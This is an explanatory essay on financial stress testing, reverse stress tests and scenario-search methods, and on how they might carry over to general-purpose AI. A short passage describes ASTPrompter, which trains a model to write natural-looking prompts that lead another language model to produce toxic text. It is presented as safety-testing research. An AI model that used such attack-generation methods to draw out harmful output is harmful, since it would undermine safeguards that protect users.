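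The Federal Reserve generally doesn't adjust its models for individual banks, so two banks with identical portfolios get identical projected losses. If a bank's data on a portfolio are too poor to use, the Federal Reserve assigns the portfolio a high loss rate, such as one that 90% of banks would stay below. An independent team reviews the models every year. For 2026, the Federal Reserve mostly reused the previous year's models, and its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) lists the few changes.

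The models also assume that each bank's balance sheet stays the same size. A bank therefore can't pass the test by assuming it would stop lending, which is the outcome the test is meant to avoid. But this assumption leaves out the reactions that Borio and colleagues consider central to a crisis, such as banks selling assets at the same time and driving prices down.

The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* gives the totals for the 32 banks tested in 2026, over nine quarters:

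| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Income minus running costs, before losses | 719 |
| Provisions for bad loans | −635 |
| Trading losses and defaults by trading partners | −37 |
| Credit losses on securities | −7 |
| Other losses | −40 |
| Profit before tax | 1 |

The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding. Credit cards account for $203 billion of loan losses, and the banks would lose 17.1% of card balances, compared with 1.5% of ordinary mortgage balances. They would still roughly break even over the period. The estimate of income is therefore as important as the estimate of losses, though it gets much less attention. If income before losses were a fifth lower, the banks would have about $144 billion less before tax, or 1.1% of their risk-weighted assets.

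The combined capital ratio starts at 12.8%, falls to 11.2% in the fourth quarter and recovers to 12.7% by the end. The fall amounts to about $200 billion of capital. It happens early partly because banks must set money aside for the loan losses they expect over the following year, and because all the trading losses occur in the first quarter. Results differ widely between banks. The ratio of First Citizens, a large regional bank, falls from 11.2% to 6.7%, while that of the broker Charles Schwab never drops below its starting level.

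### What the result means for a bank

A large American bank's capital requirement has up to three parts: a minimum of 4.5%, a stress capital buffer, and a surcharge for the few banks whose failure would do most damage worldwide. The stress test determines the buffer, which, as the Levy Economics Institute gives it, is

stress capital buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of dividends)

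If a bank's ratio falls by 3 points in the test and its dividends are worth 0.5 points, its buffer is 3.5% and its requirement without a surcharge is 8%. A bank that enters a severe recession with 8% should still have the 4.5% minimum at the worst point. A bank that drops below its requirement faces automatic limits on bonuses and payments to shareholders, according to Banking Exchange's *Fed to introduce capital restrictions on large banks*. It doesn't have to close or stop lending.

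For many banks, the stress test result makes no difference to the capital buffer they must hold. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) shows 14 of 33 banks with a buffer of exactly 2.5%, the lowest allowed. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve froze all buffers until 2027 while it reviewed public comments on its models, so that year's results did not change any bank's buffer. Governor Michael Barr dissented, objecting to keeping buffers "at outdated levels" (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, 2026).

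The freeze gives First Citizens a smaller buffer than the usual formula would have. The bank's ratio fell by 4.5 points in its first test, in 2026, so the formula would have set a buffer of at least 4.5%, but under the freeze it has 2.5%. The freeze can also disadvantage a bank. Deutsche Bank's main American company keeps a buffer of 11.5%, although its ratio fell by only 8.2 points in 2026.

From 2028 the Federal Reserve will base each bank's capital buffer on the average of its last two tests, to make requirements less volatile. Some of that volatility comes from the models. The Federal Reserve attributed part of the small fall in capital in the 2025 test to "unintended volatility" in them, according to Reg Report's *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025). Averaging reduces this noise, but it also delays the response to a real change in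 risk. The new rules also provide for public comment on scenarios and major model changes. They passed by six votes to one, with Barr opposed, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official quoted there, would go further and stop using the test to set capital. He wants supervisors to use a flexible test to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

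### The 2025 British test

In 2025 the Bank of England tested seven lenders against almost the opposite kind of recession, in which a global supply shock raises inflation and central banks raise interest rates to control it even as the economy shrinks. British unemployment reaches 8.5%, house prices fall by 28% and the Bank's interest rate rises to 8%, according to Mortgage Solutions' *UK banks able to support economy if house prices plummet* (2025). The lenders' combined capital ratio falls from 14.5% to 11.0% in the first year. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) says that no lender had to strengthen its capital, and that most of the room above the requirements came from capital the banks held by choice and are free to run down.

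The Bank of England (2025) also uses a different method, which combines its own estimates with those of the banks, and it now runs the full test only every other year.

The Levy Economics Institute's main criticism of the American test is that it cannot produce a recession like the one in the British test, because its model of the economy treats inflation as a result of strong demand. American banks also earn more interest when rates are higher, and the models include that income in the projections. The banks' combined fall in capital shrank from 2.8 points in the 2024 test to 1.8 in 2025 and 1.6 in 2026, the smallest of the seven annual results that the Federal Reserve (2026) compares. In the Institute's view, the test thus counts the extra interest from high rates but misses much of the fall they cause in the market value of bonds and fixed-rate loans that banks already own.

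The criticism of the scenario is persuasive, since the British test shows that a supervisor can write one with higher rates. It is less clear that American banks would do worse under it. Higher rates raise some banks' interest income by more than they reduce the value of their assets. But a supervisor has to run the test to learn which banks would suffer.

### The 2009 American test

In early 2009, investors could not tell which American banks were solvent, and many banks struggled to raise money. The authorities tested the 19 largest, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets, and published the results bank by bank on 7 May. In the adverse scenario, the 19 would lose about $600 billion over two years. The authorities told ten of them to add a total of about $75 billion of capital, including $34 billion at Bank of America.

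The Treasury had promised to provide capital to any bank that could not raise enough from investors. This made a bad result much less dangerous to publish, because investors and depositors knew that the bank would get the money it needed. Without the promise, news that a bank was $34 billion short might have started a run on it. Nine of the ten banks covered their shortfalls without new public money, and only GMAC, which mainly financed car purchases, needed more from the Treasury.

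Economists have tried to separate the effect of the information from the effect of the promise of public money. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, studied share prices around the announcements. They found that investors had largely worked out in advance which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much. Share prices responded to the size of the gaps, so the published figures gave investors new information. The study can't show how prices would have responded to the same figures without the promise.

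The test succeeded without predicting the recession well. Its adverse scenario had unemployment averaging 8.9% in 2009, which many critics at the time thought too mild. Unemployment actually averaged 9.3% that year, but was lower than in the scenario in 2010. The banks came through the recession with capital they would not otherwise have raised so quickly.

### Banks that passed and then failed

Supervisors have also declared institutions sound shortly before they collapsed, for a different reason in each case.

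Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy and guarantee a large share of American mortgages. A 1992 law required their regulator to set their capital requirements with a stress test. The regulator still classed both companies as adequately capitalised in the summer of 2008, and the government took control of them that September. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that predicted mortgage defaults. They found that the regulator never updated the model's parameters while the rule was in force, although the mortgage market changed greatly. The assumed fall in house prices was also too small. Each fault alone led the test to underestimate losses considerably. Both were failures of maintenance, in that data available before the crisis would have exposed at least the first.

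In July 2010, European supervisors published tests of 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion, and Ireland's two largest banks passed. By the end of November the Irish government had accepted an international rescue worth €85 billion, mainly because of its banks. The test had applied losses only to the government bonds that banks held for trading, not to the larger amount they intended to keep. It had also badly underestimated losses on Irish property loans. When the Irish central bank repeated the exercise in March 2011, with outside specialists examining the loans, it found that four banks needed another €24 billion. European governments had no common fund to cover a shortfall in 2010. Supervisors who found a large one would have had no obvious way to deal with it, which gave them a reason not to look too closely.

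Dexia, a Belgian and French bank that lent mainly to local governments, did well in the next European test, in July 2011. Its capital ratio in the adverse scenario was 10.4%, more than twice the pass mark of 5%. But Dexia had financed long-term loans with short-term borrowing, which lenders stopped renewing because they were nervous about its bonds from weaker European governments. In October, Belgium bought its Belgian business for €4 billion, and three governments agreed to guarantee its borrowing. The test measured capital and did not assess whether the bank could keep borrowing, so even an accurate estimate of losses might not have revealed the problem.

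Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 for a related reason. It had invested its customers' deposits in long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. The Federal Reserve then raised its main rate from near zero to more than 4.5% within a year, and the bonds lost much of their value. When the bank announced a loss on selling some of them, customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve's severe scenarios of the preceding years had all kept short-term rates near zero or lowered them to that level. The bank had also grown so fast that it had not yet taken the test, and its first was due in 2024.

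An earlier test with the same kind of scenario would probably not have helped, since falling rates make bonds more valuable. In the 2026 test, such gains add $43 billion to the capital of the banks that count them. Even a scenario with rising rates would have missed much of the damage. The Federal Reserve explains that American banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size can leave unrealised gains and losses on bonds out of their capital. The bank's capital ratio could therefore have looked healthy while its bonds were losing value. British rules require banks to hold capital against this risk, and the Bank of England cites Silicon Valley Bank as a reminder of why the risk matters.

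Harsher scenarios would have dealt with only part of the problem. The Irish banks needed better estimates of losses on the loans they already had. Dexia and Silicon Valley Bank needed a test of whether lenders and depositors would stay, which a capital ratio doesn't measure.

### The 2020 pandemic

In February 2020, the Federal Reserve published its severe scenario for that year. Within weeks, governments were closing large parts of their economies to slow the spread of Covid-19, a shutdown that no bank scenario had described.

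| | 2020 severe scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10%, in the third quarter of 2021 | 14.8%, in April 2020 |
| Fall in output | 8.5%, over nearly two years | about 9%, in two quarters |
| Share prices | down 50% | down 34%, then recovered by August |
| House prices | down 28% | up about 10% during 2020 |

The scenario uses quarterly averages, and average quarterly unemployment peaked at 13%, still well above the scenario. Job losses were worse and much faster than in the test, while property and share prices did better.

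The large American banks kept lending and none failed. Their combined capital ratio rose from 12% to 13% over the year. Supporters of the reforms attribute much of this to capital. The banks in the American tests had substantially increased their capital in the years after 2009, so they entered the pandemic with large buffers. The Bank of England argues that British banks could keep supporting households and businesses through recent shocks because regulation since the crisis had made them more resilient and because the Bank lowered one of the required buffers in bad times.

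Others attribute the banks' survival to government support. In March 2020 Congress approved a package of about $2.2 trillion, with payments to households, much higher unemployment benefits, and forgivable loans to small firms. After-tax household income rose while millions of people were out of work, so borrowers could keep paying. The Federal Reserve also promised to buy corporate bonds, which let companies borrow from investors. On this view, the banks never faced the losses that 14% unemployment would normally cause, so their survival is weak evidence about whether they had enough capital. Neel Kashkari, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, did not trust the banks' buffers and wrote in April 2020 that the largest banks should raise $200 billion.

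In June 2020 the Federal Reserve ran an extra exercise to estimate banks' losses in three versions of the pandemic recession, with unemployment peaking between 15.6% and 19.5%. It left out the stimulus payments and the extra unemployment benefit. The exercise projected loan losses of $560 billion to $700 billion and a fall in the banks' combined capital ratio from 12% to between 9.5% and 7.7%. Most banks stayed well capitalised, but several came close to the minimum in the worse versions.

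If those estimates are about right, most large banks had enough capital to survive without the support, but some might have cut lending sharply, which would have deepened the recession. In that case, capital probably explains why most of the banks stayed solvent, while government support probably did more to keep losses small and credit flowing. But the estimates came from models fitted to earlier recessions, and nobody can check them against a pandemic without government support.

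In June 2020, while the outcome was still uncertain, the Federal Reserve barred large banks from buying back their own shares and capped their dividends, which kept more capital inside the banks.

### Buffers and powers to act for AI

The stress-test scenarios were poor forecasts in 2009, 2020 and 2023. This did limited harm in 2009 and 2020 because the banks had or quickly raised capital that could absorb losses from any cause, and because the authorities could order them to keep or increase it. In the 2023 case, Silicon Valley Bank's regulators had similar powers but used them too slowly, and the bank's capital did not reflect its losses. The tests have been useful more because of the capital buffer and the authorities' power to act than because the scenarios were accurate. Stress tests could therefore help with general-purpose AI even if nobody can describe in advance the crisis in which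 people will rely on it, but only if AI has something like the banks' capital buffer and the authorities' power to act.

Developers and public authorities have some power to act. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can restrict it, change it or switch it off within hours, but not if it has published the model for others to download. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

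AI mostly lacks an equivalent of a bank's capital buffer. A well-capitalized developer could compensate people after a failure, but its money wouldn't help a hospital treat patients if the hospital's AI system gave bad advice during an emergency. The nearest equivalent is a reserve that the user keeps, such as staff who can still do the work or an older system that is still running. Users can pay for such reserves, but there is generally no test to determine how large they should be, and no requirement like the stress capital buffer to keep them.

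The lack of a buffer also makes the power to act less useful. Supervisors can make a bank safer by ordering it to raise capital, and the bank can keep lending. But if a developer withdraws a faulty model during a crisis, its users lose the service just when they need it, without a replacement.

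## Reverse stress tests and the search for scenarios nobody wrote down

In an ordinary stress test, someone chooses a scenario and a model calculates the loss. A reverse stress test starts from a loss or outright failure and works back to conditions that would cause it. The Financial Services Authority required British banks to run such tests from the end of 2010.

Supervisors ask for reverse stress tests partly because of the incentive problem Haldane described. Staff who design an ordinary test can pick a mild scenario and report that the bank is safe. In a reverse test they can't, because the severity of the outcome is fixed in advance. They can still pick an absurd scenario, such as an asteroid strike, which managers will ignore. The hard part is finding a scenario that is both bad enough and believable. Banks mostly rely on imagination to find one, but mathematicians and engineers have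 also developed search methods.

### The European test of 2026

ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes an exercise in which 110 banks each had to write a scenario of geopolitical events that would lower the bank's capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. For a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, that means losing roughly €3 billion. The ECB based the target on past losses. Over the past 15 to 20 years, when a national banking sector in the EU lost capital, the median fall was about 2.25 to 2.5 points in a year. A healthy bank could survive a fall of 3 points, so the test started from serious damage rather than failure. Banks could not assume any new government support. Such support had made the 2020 pandemic hard to interpret as a test of capital.

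The banks wrote very different scenarios, including wars, sanctions, cyberattacks and interruptions to energy supplies. About a quarter named a Middle East conflict that included the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. Pielichata (2026), in *Crisis?*, criticises the exercise for missing the trouble in the strait, and notes that some banks had concentrated on tariffs. ECB Banking Supervision points out that it had asked for the scenario most relevant to each bank, not the most likely one. This is a reasonable defence, since a bank that lends mainly to exporters may have more to fear from tariffs. But a bank that tests only tariffs learns very little about what would happen if its customers' fuel bills doubled.

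Some banks needed much larger economic shocks than others to reach the target. ECB Banking Supervision says this may be because the bank carries little risk or because its models barely respond to the scenario, and the size of the shock alone isn't enough to tell which. Many banks also planned similar rescue measures, which would work less well if they all took them at once. Banks generally understood how geopolitical events could affect their capital and their funding, but many of their stress-testing frameworks did not capture well how losses and withdrawals of funding can worsen each other, as happened in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

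### Searching by distance

A bank that writes its own scenario can overlook a worse one that is just as plausible. In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) instead define a set of scenarios that are plausible enough to consider and use a computer to find the one in which the bank loses most.

Their measure of plausibility is the Mahalanobis distance, which extends the idea of "so many standard deviations from the average" to several risk factors at once:

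distance = √((r − μ)′ S⁻¹ (r − μ))

Here r is the list of changes in the scenario, μ is the list of changes the bank expects, and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each factor varies and how closely the factors move together. The prime mark turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works. If two markets usually fall together, the distance from normal is short when both fall and long when one falls and the other rises.

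If the bank's losses are proportional to the changes, the search has an exact answer. Let w be the list of the bank's exposures and h the largest distance allowed. Then:

worst loss = h × √(w′Sw)

The square root is simply the standard deviation of the portfolio's value. Suppose a bank has £100 million in one market with a volatility of 2% and £50 million in another with a volatility of 1%. A move of one standard deviation costs it £2 million in the first market and £0.5 million in the second, so:

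w′Sw = 2² + 0.5² + 2 × correlation × 2 × 0.5

| | No correlation | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the portfolio | £2.06 million | £2.42 million |
| Worst loss when h = 3 | £6.2 million | £7.3 million |
| Fall in the first market in that scenario | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Fall in the second market in that scenario | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Distance at which the loss reaches £10 million | 4.9 | 4.1 |

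The last row is a reverse stress test. It starts from a loss of £10 million and gives the distance of the most plausible scenario that would cause that loss.

The method also shows how to fill in factors that a scenario leaves out. If a tester specifies only that the first market falls by 6%, then with a correlation of 0.8 the most plausible assumption is that the second falls by 2.4%, which puts the scenario at a distance of 3. Leaving the second market unchanged makes the scenario less plausible, raising the distance to 5.

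For a simple portfolio like this one, the search adds little to value-at-risk. On the normal curve, the worst loss at a distance of 2.33 is exactly the 99% value-at-risk, although the search also identifies the scenario behind it. The benefit is much larger when losses are not proportional to the changes. Breuer and colleagues took a portfolio of 100 loans of €10,000 each, on which the bank expects to earn €16,000. In one version the customers borrow in euros, and in the other they borrow in Swiss francs but earn euros. For customers with about a 2% chance of default, the expected results were:

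| Scenario | Euro loans | Swiss franc loans |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | €16,000 profit | €16,001 profit |
| Output falls by 3% (distance 5.42) | €14,249 profit | €15,950 profit |
| Worst case at the same distance | €13,291 profit | €98,101 loss |

When the franc rises, customers with franc loans owe more in euros, and many of them can't pay. A bank that tested the loans against a deep recession would miss this danger and conclude that they were almost free of risk, even though an equally plausible rise in the franc would cause losses larger than the €80,000 of capital that regulators required against them.

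A well-informed tester would have thought of the exchange rate without a computer. An earlier version of the work, *Macro Stress Testing and Worst Case Analysis of Loan Portfolios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2008), includes a hand-picked scenario in which the euro falls by 20% against the franc. The bank loses €53,337 in that scenario and €68,023 in the worst case the search finds at the same distance. Most of the search's value lies in identifying the right risk factor.

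The choice of h can change which currency move appears most dangerous. For franc loans to safer customers, the worst scenario within a distance of 4 is a weaker franc, and the bank earns €13,859. Within a distance of 6, the worst scenario is a much stronger franc, with the euro at 1.19 francs, and the bank loses €135,203. A bank that searched only as far as 4 would have protected itself against a move in the wrong direction. The euro did fall below 1.19 francs in 2011, but the fall took about three years and the model covers only one year.

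The search is only as accurate as the covariance matrix, which comes from past data. If the two markets in the first example were uncorrelated in the calm years but have a correlation of 0.8 in a crisis, the bank will underestimate its worst loss by about 15%. A single matrix also can't describe markets that behave in several distinct ways. *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas* (2024) gives the example of a five-currency portfolio that has large losses under more than one pattern of movements. A method that returns only the most likely scenario would find only one of these patterns.

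### Searching over models

Because the baseline model may itself be wrong, Glasserman and Xu (2014) search over models instead of scenarios. They ask how large the expected loss could be under any probability model that is close enough to the bank's own. They measure closeness by relative entropy:

relative entropy = sum over all outcomes of q × ln(q ÷ p)

In this formula, p is the probability of an outcome under the baseline model and q its probability under the alternative. Relative entropy is zero if the models agree. If the alternative is true, relative entropy is the average amount by which each new observation shifts the logarithm of the odds towards it. With a relative entropy of 0.1, it would take about 30 observations to reach odds of 20 to 1, so a bank with data on only a few crises can't rule out such an alternative.

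If η is the largest relative entropy allowed, L is the loss and E is an average under the baseline model, then:

worst expected loss = the minimum, over all θ > 0, of (ln E[e^(θL)] + η) ÷ θ

The model that produces this loss multiplies the baseline probability of each outcome by e^(θL), then rescales the results to sum to one. This makes bad outcomes more likely, and the worst ones gain most. When losses are normally distributed, the formula reduces to the baseline average loss plus √(2η) standard deviations. For the two correlated markets above, η = 4.5 again gives £7.3 million, but this is now an average loss rather than the loss in a single scenario.

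Suppose, in an invented example, that the baseline gives a crisis a probability of 1%, and that the bank loses £100 million in a crisis and nothing otherwise. Its expected loss is £1 million. With η = 0.1, the worst nearby model raises the probability of a crisis to 8% and the expected loss to £8 million. If the baseline probability is only one in a million, the same η raises it to 1.2%, 12,000 times the baseline. But a baseline probability of zero stays zero however large η is, because multiplying zero by e^(θL) gives zero, and any alternative that allows the event has infinite relative entropy.

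The search therefore always excludes events that the baseline treats as impossible, and this problem is common. Historical simulation, which many banks use for value-at-risk, gives a probability of 1/250 to each of the last 250 days and zero to everything else. Even if the search puts all the weight on the worst day, the expected loss can't exceed what the bank would have lost on that day. A bank can add unprecedented events to the baseline with a tiny probability, but only if someone has thought of them.

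The formula fails in the opposite way when losses have fat tails. For the Student's t distribution that Taleb used, E[e^(θL)] is infinite for every θ above zero, so the worst expected loss is infinite even for a very small η. Glasserman and Xu use a different measure of closeness in such cases.

*Model Risk Measurement under Wasserstein Distance* (2018) proposes a measure that can include outcomes the baseline model excludes. If the baseline assumes that a share's volatility is fixed, for example, relative entropy excludes every model in which volatility varies. The Wasserstein distance depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one model into the other. A small amount of probability can therefore move to an outcome the baseline excluded if that outcome is near one the baseline allowed. This requires a way to measure how far apart two outcomes are, which is easy for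 share prices.

### Machines that look for accidents

Machine learning researchers have adopted the same mathematics. Developers normally train a model to reduce its average error. In distributionally robust training, they try to reduce its average error on the worst of a set of data distributions. The set may contain every distribution within a given relative entropy of the training data, or one distribution for each group in a list. For instance, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues trained image classifiers to distinguish waterbirds from land birds, using pictures in which most waterbirds had water behind them. After ordinary training, a classifier often failed on waterbirds shown against land. Training it to reduce the error on the worst group made it much more accurate on those pictures, but the researchers had to specify the groups in advance.

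Adaptive stress testing looks for the failures themselves. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a prototype of ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Serious failures of such a system are so rare that random simulations produce very few of them. The method works as follows:

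1. A simulator flies two or more aircraft towards each other, with the collision-avoidance system switched on.
2. At each moment, a learning algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as errors in the sensors or changes in how the pilots fly.
3. The algorithm earns a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability of each disturbance, so unlikely disturbances cost it points.
4. It earns more if the aircraft nearly collide, which means that they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If they don't, it loses points according to how far apart they stayed.
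5. It repeats the flight many times and learns which choices earn the most.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the algorithm in effect searches for the most likely path to an accident. That path may contain nothing unusual. Ten disturbances with a probability of one half each have a joint probability of about one in a thousand, so together they are about ten times as likely as a single one-in-ten-thousand disturbance. People who write scenarios by hand tend to think of a single dramatic event.

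The researchers found near-collisions in encounters between two aircraft and among three, and these were more likely to occur than the ones random simulation found with the same computing time. In some of them, a pilot responded late to an instruction, just as the two aircraft were crossing in altitude. Engineers can act on a finding like this because it gives them a complete sequence of events to replay. But the algorithm can choose only from the disturbances in the simulator, so it can't find an accident whose cause the programmers left out.

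Language models may widen the range of scenarios available for testing. In *ChatScene* (2024), Zhang, Xu and Li used one to describe dangerous traffic situations in words and convert the descriptions into code for a driving simulator. Self-driving software collided more often in these situations than in those from earlier generators. After the researchers retrained the software on them, it collided less often. A language model can generate a situation that no programmer listed, but its output is based on human writing and doesn't include a reliable probability for each situation.

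### Why plausibility is hard to measure in language

To apply any of these methods to general-purpose AI, a tester needs to know how plausible each input is. Hardy, Liu and colleagues tried to account for this plausibility in *ASTPrompter* (2024), which applies adaptive stress testing to language models. They trained one model to write prompts that would lead a second model to produce toxic text, and rewarded it for prompts to which the second model assigned a high probability. Earlier automated attacks often produced gibberish that ordinary users would never type. The new prompts read much more like normal text and still drew toxic output, at least from the small models in the experiment.

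This solves only part of the problem, because the probability of a sentence is different from the probability of the situation it describes. "My bank has stopped paying out" is ordinary English in any year, but the chance that a hundred thousand people will type it on the same morning depends on the state of the banks, and the language model's word probabilities contain almost no information about that.

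A tester could also convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester could then estimate a covariance matrix and calculate distances as Breuer and colleagues do. But different embedding models give different distances, and there is no agreed way to choose between them. The distance can also be small between texts with very different consequences. For example, "take twenty tablets" differs from "take two tablets" by only one word, but may be lethal when the other is not.

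The choice of scale causes problems even in finance. Breuer shows in *Overcoming dimensional dependence of worst case scenarios and maximum loss* that the worst loss in a search over individual scenarios depends on the coordinates that describe them, so the result can change if a bank uses the logarithms of prices instead of the prices. He proves that the problem disappears if the search covers probability distributions within a given relative entropy of a baseline. For AI, however, this brings back the problem of impossible events. A developer's baseline would be a collection of prompts from ordinary use, which lacks most of the questions that people would ask in a new kind of crisis.

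Severity is equally hard to measure. A bank's loss is an amount of money, and a near miss between aircraft can be defined as coming within 500 feet of each other. But for most uses of a language model, someone has to decide what counts as failure and how much worse one bad answer is than another. Search methods are therefore most useful for AI with narrow tasks and numerical inputs, such as a model that decides on loan applications. For open-ended conversation, people still have to judge which scenarios are "plausible but severe".

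### Written scenarios for advanced AI

Some researchers accept this and try to make the judgement more systematic. Two papers from December 2025, mostly by researchers at the French non-profit SaferAI, apply methods from nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries to advanced AI. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that AI companies mostly measure what their models can do. A high score on a hacking test reveals a source of danger, but not who would use it, against whom, or how much damage would follow. They suggest that developers set out the steps from the danger to the harm and estimate how likely each one is. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already includes this in some form. Independent experts would audit the estimates, and regulators would compare them with limits set in advance.

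Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain how to make the estimates. They developed their method for cyberattacks, and it has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining their lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gave 560 possibilities. They keep a few that are plausible, mostly have precedents, and cover the main ways in which AI helps attackers.
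2. Divide each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, mainly its scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty.
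6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range for the total harm.

The basic calculation is multiplication. Suppose that 50 groups each make four attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $5 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $60 million, $40 million of it due to AI. The second step resembles a reverse stress test because the researchers start from a successful attack and work back to everything that must happen first. Engineers call this fault tree analysis.

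The method depends on experts at almost every stage. They make their estimates separately, discuss them, and then revise them. To check whether reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer and tested only whether he would notice wrong numbers in scenarios he was given. It didn't test whether he would notice a missing scenario, which is much harder.

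Experts are also scarce. One scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried using a language model to simulate five cybersecurity specialists. Its estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. This reduces the expert time needed to estimate the risk of a known scenario, but a model trained on reports of past attacks is likely to miss many of the possibilities that the reports' writers missed.

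Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours attacks that have happened before, which they consider acceptable for a 12-month forecast. They also expect to underestimate the total when damage has fat tails. Their calculations could include a "leak" term, an allowance for routes to success that nobody has modelled, but they set it to zero for simplicity. As with a zero in Glasserman and Xu's baseline, no later step in the calculation can bring the missing route back. Even a rough positive number would be better, since the true chance of an unlisted route is above zero.

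The method also leaves out much of what could go wrong when people rely on AI in a crisis. It suits events with a clear beginning, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. Murray and colleagues make no claims about diffuse risks that build up through many small effects. For example, if millions of worried savers acted on similar advice from the same model, there would be no attacker, and each answer might look reasonable on its own.

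Asking more people can reduce the number of omissions. If ten groups of experts worked independently and each had a one in four chance of naming a particular event, the chance that all ten would miss it would be about 6%. The European exercise collected scenarios from 110 banks, each with its own view of what could hurt it. An AI regulator could similarly ask hospitals, banks and power companies which failures of an AI system would stop them from operating, and what might cause those failures. They wouldn't need a measure of distance between texts to answer, because they would start from a breakdown they can recognise. But people in the same industry tend to read the same news and remember the same disasters, so ten of their lists would miss more events than ten independent ones.

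## Model risk guidance from 2011 to 2026

Stress tests and scenario searches rely on models, so a bank also needs to check whether its models are sound. This is called model risk management, and American supervisors published their expectations for it in April 2011. Nine months later JPMorgan Chase, which had a reputation for careful risk management, switched to a faulty value-at-risk model. By the end of 2012 the bank had lost about $6.2 billion on the trades whose risk the model was supposed to measure.

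### The London Whale

The losses came from the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. Their positions were so large that competitors nicknamed one trader the London Whale. A Senate subcommittee investigated. Its chairman, Carl Levin, summarised the findings in *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a letter to bank regulators from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

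In late 2011, senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which would lower the bank's capital requirement. The traders estimated that selling enough of the portfolio would cost $400 million to $516 million. As a cheaper alternative, their manager proposed getting about $7 billion of the reduction by changing the models and only $2 billion by changing the positions.

One of the changes was a new value-at-risk model, whose developer told investigators he had been pressured to finish part of the work in two months. In January 2012, the office exceeded the value-at-risk limit for the entire bank on four days in a row. Its staff hurried the new model through approval instead of selling, predicting that it would lower the figure by 44%. On the first day the figure fell by 50%. The traders could then keep buying, and the face value of their contracts grew from $51 billion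 to $157 billion in three months. The old model would have shown them far over the limit. In May the bank admitted that the new model was wrong and brought the old one back, which nearly doubled the office's reported value-at-risk.

The new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied trading data by hand, and one formula was wrong. To measure how much a rate had changed, the developer meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates. The spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

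intended: (new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)

actual: (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

If a rate rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, the intended formula gives a change of 18% and the actual one gives 9%. The error halves every change, so the market looks half as volatile. JPMorgan's own investigators could not determine how much of the fall in value-at-risk came from this mistake, partly because they did not know whether it affected every contract.

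The staff had an argument for replacing the old model. Losses should have exceeded its estimate on about five days in a hundred, but according to the developer this had not happened once in the previous year. If trading days were independent, an accurate model would go a full year without such a loss about once in 370,000 years. The old model therefore probably overstated the risk in that calm year. But that record did not show how accurate the model would be for a portfolio that was about to triple in size. When the subcommittee compared the two models over the whole episode, it found the old one much more accurate.

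Another of the bank's models gave a clearer warning. It estimated, at 99% confidence, how much the office could lose in a year of severe market stress. The estimate more than quadrupled in under seven weeks, reaching $6.3 billion by the end of February. A senior risk manager called the result "garbage". The estimate was close to the final loss partly by luck, since it was for a very bad year and 2012 was fairly calm for credit markets. Even so, the jump was a good reason to pause and investigate, and the traders made some of their most damaging purchases afterward, in the second half of March.

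### What the 2011 guidance asked for

JPMorgan should have been following the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number. It defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could include expert opinion, but the output had to be quantitative.

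The agencies told banks to keep an inventory of their models, with each model's purpose and inputs, any restrictions on its use, and the dates of past and planned checks. Banks were then expected to put the most effort into the models that could do the most damage.

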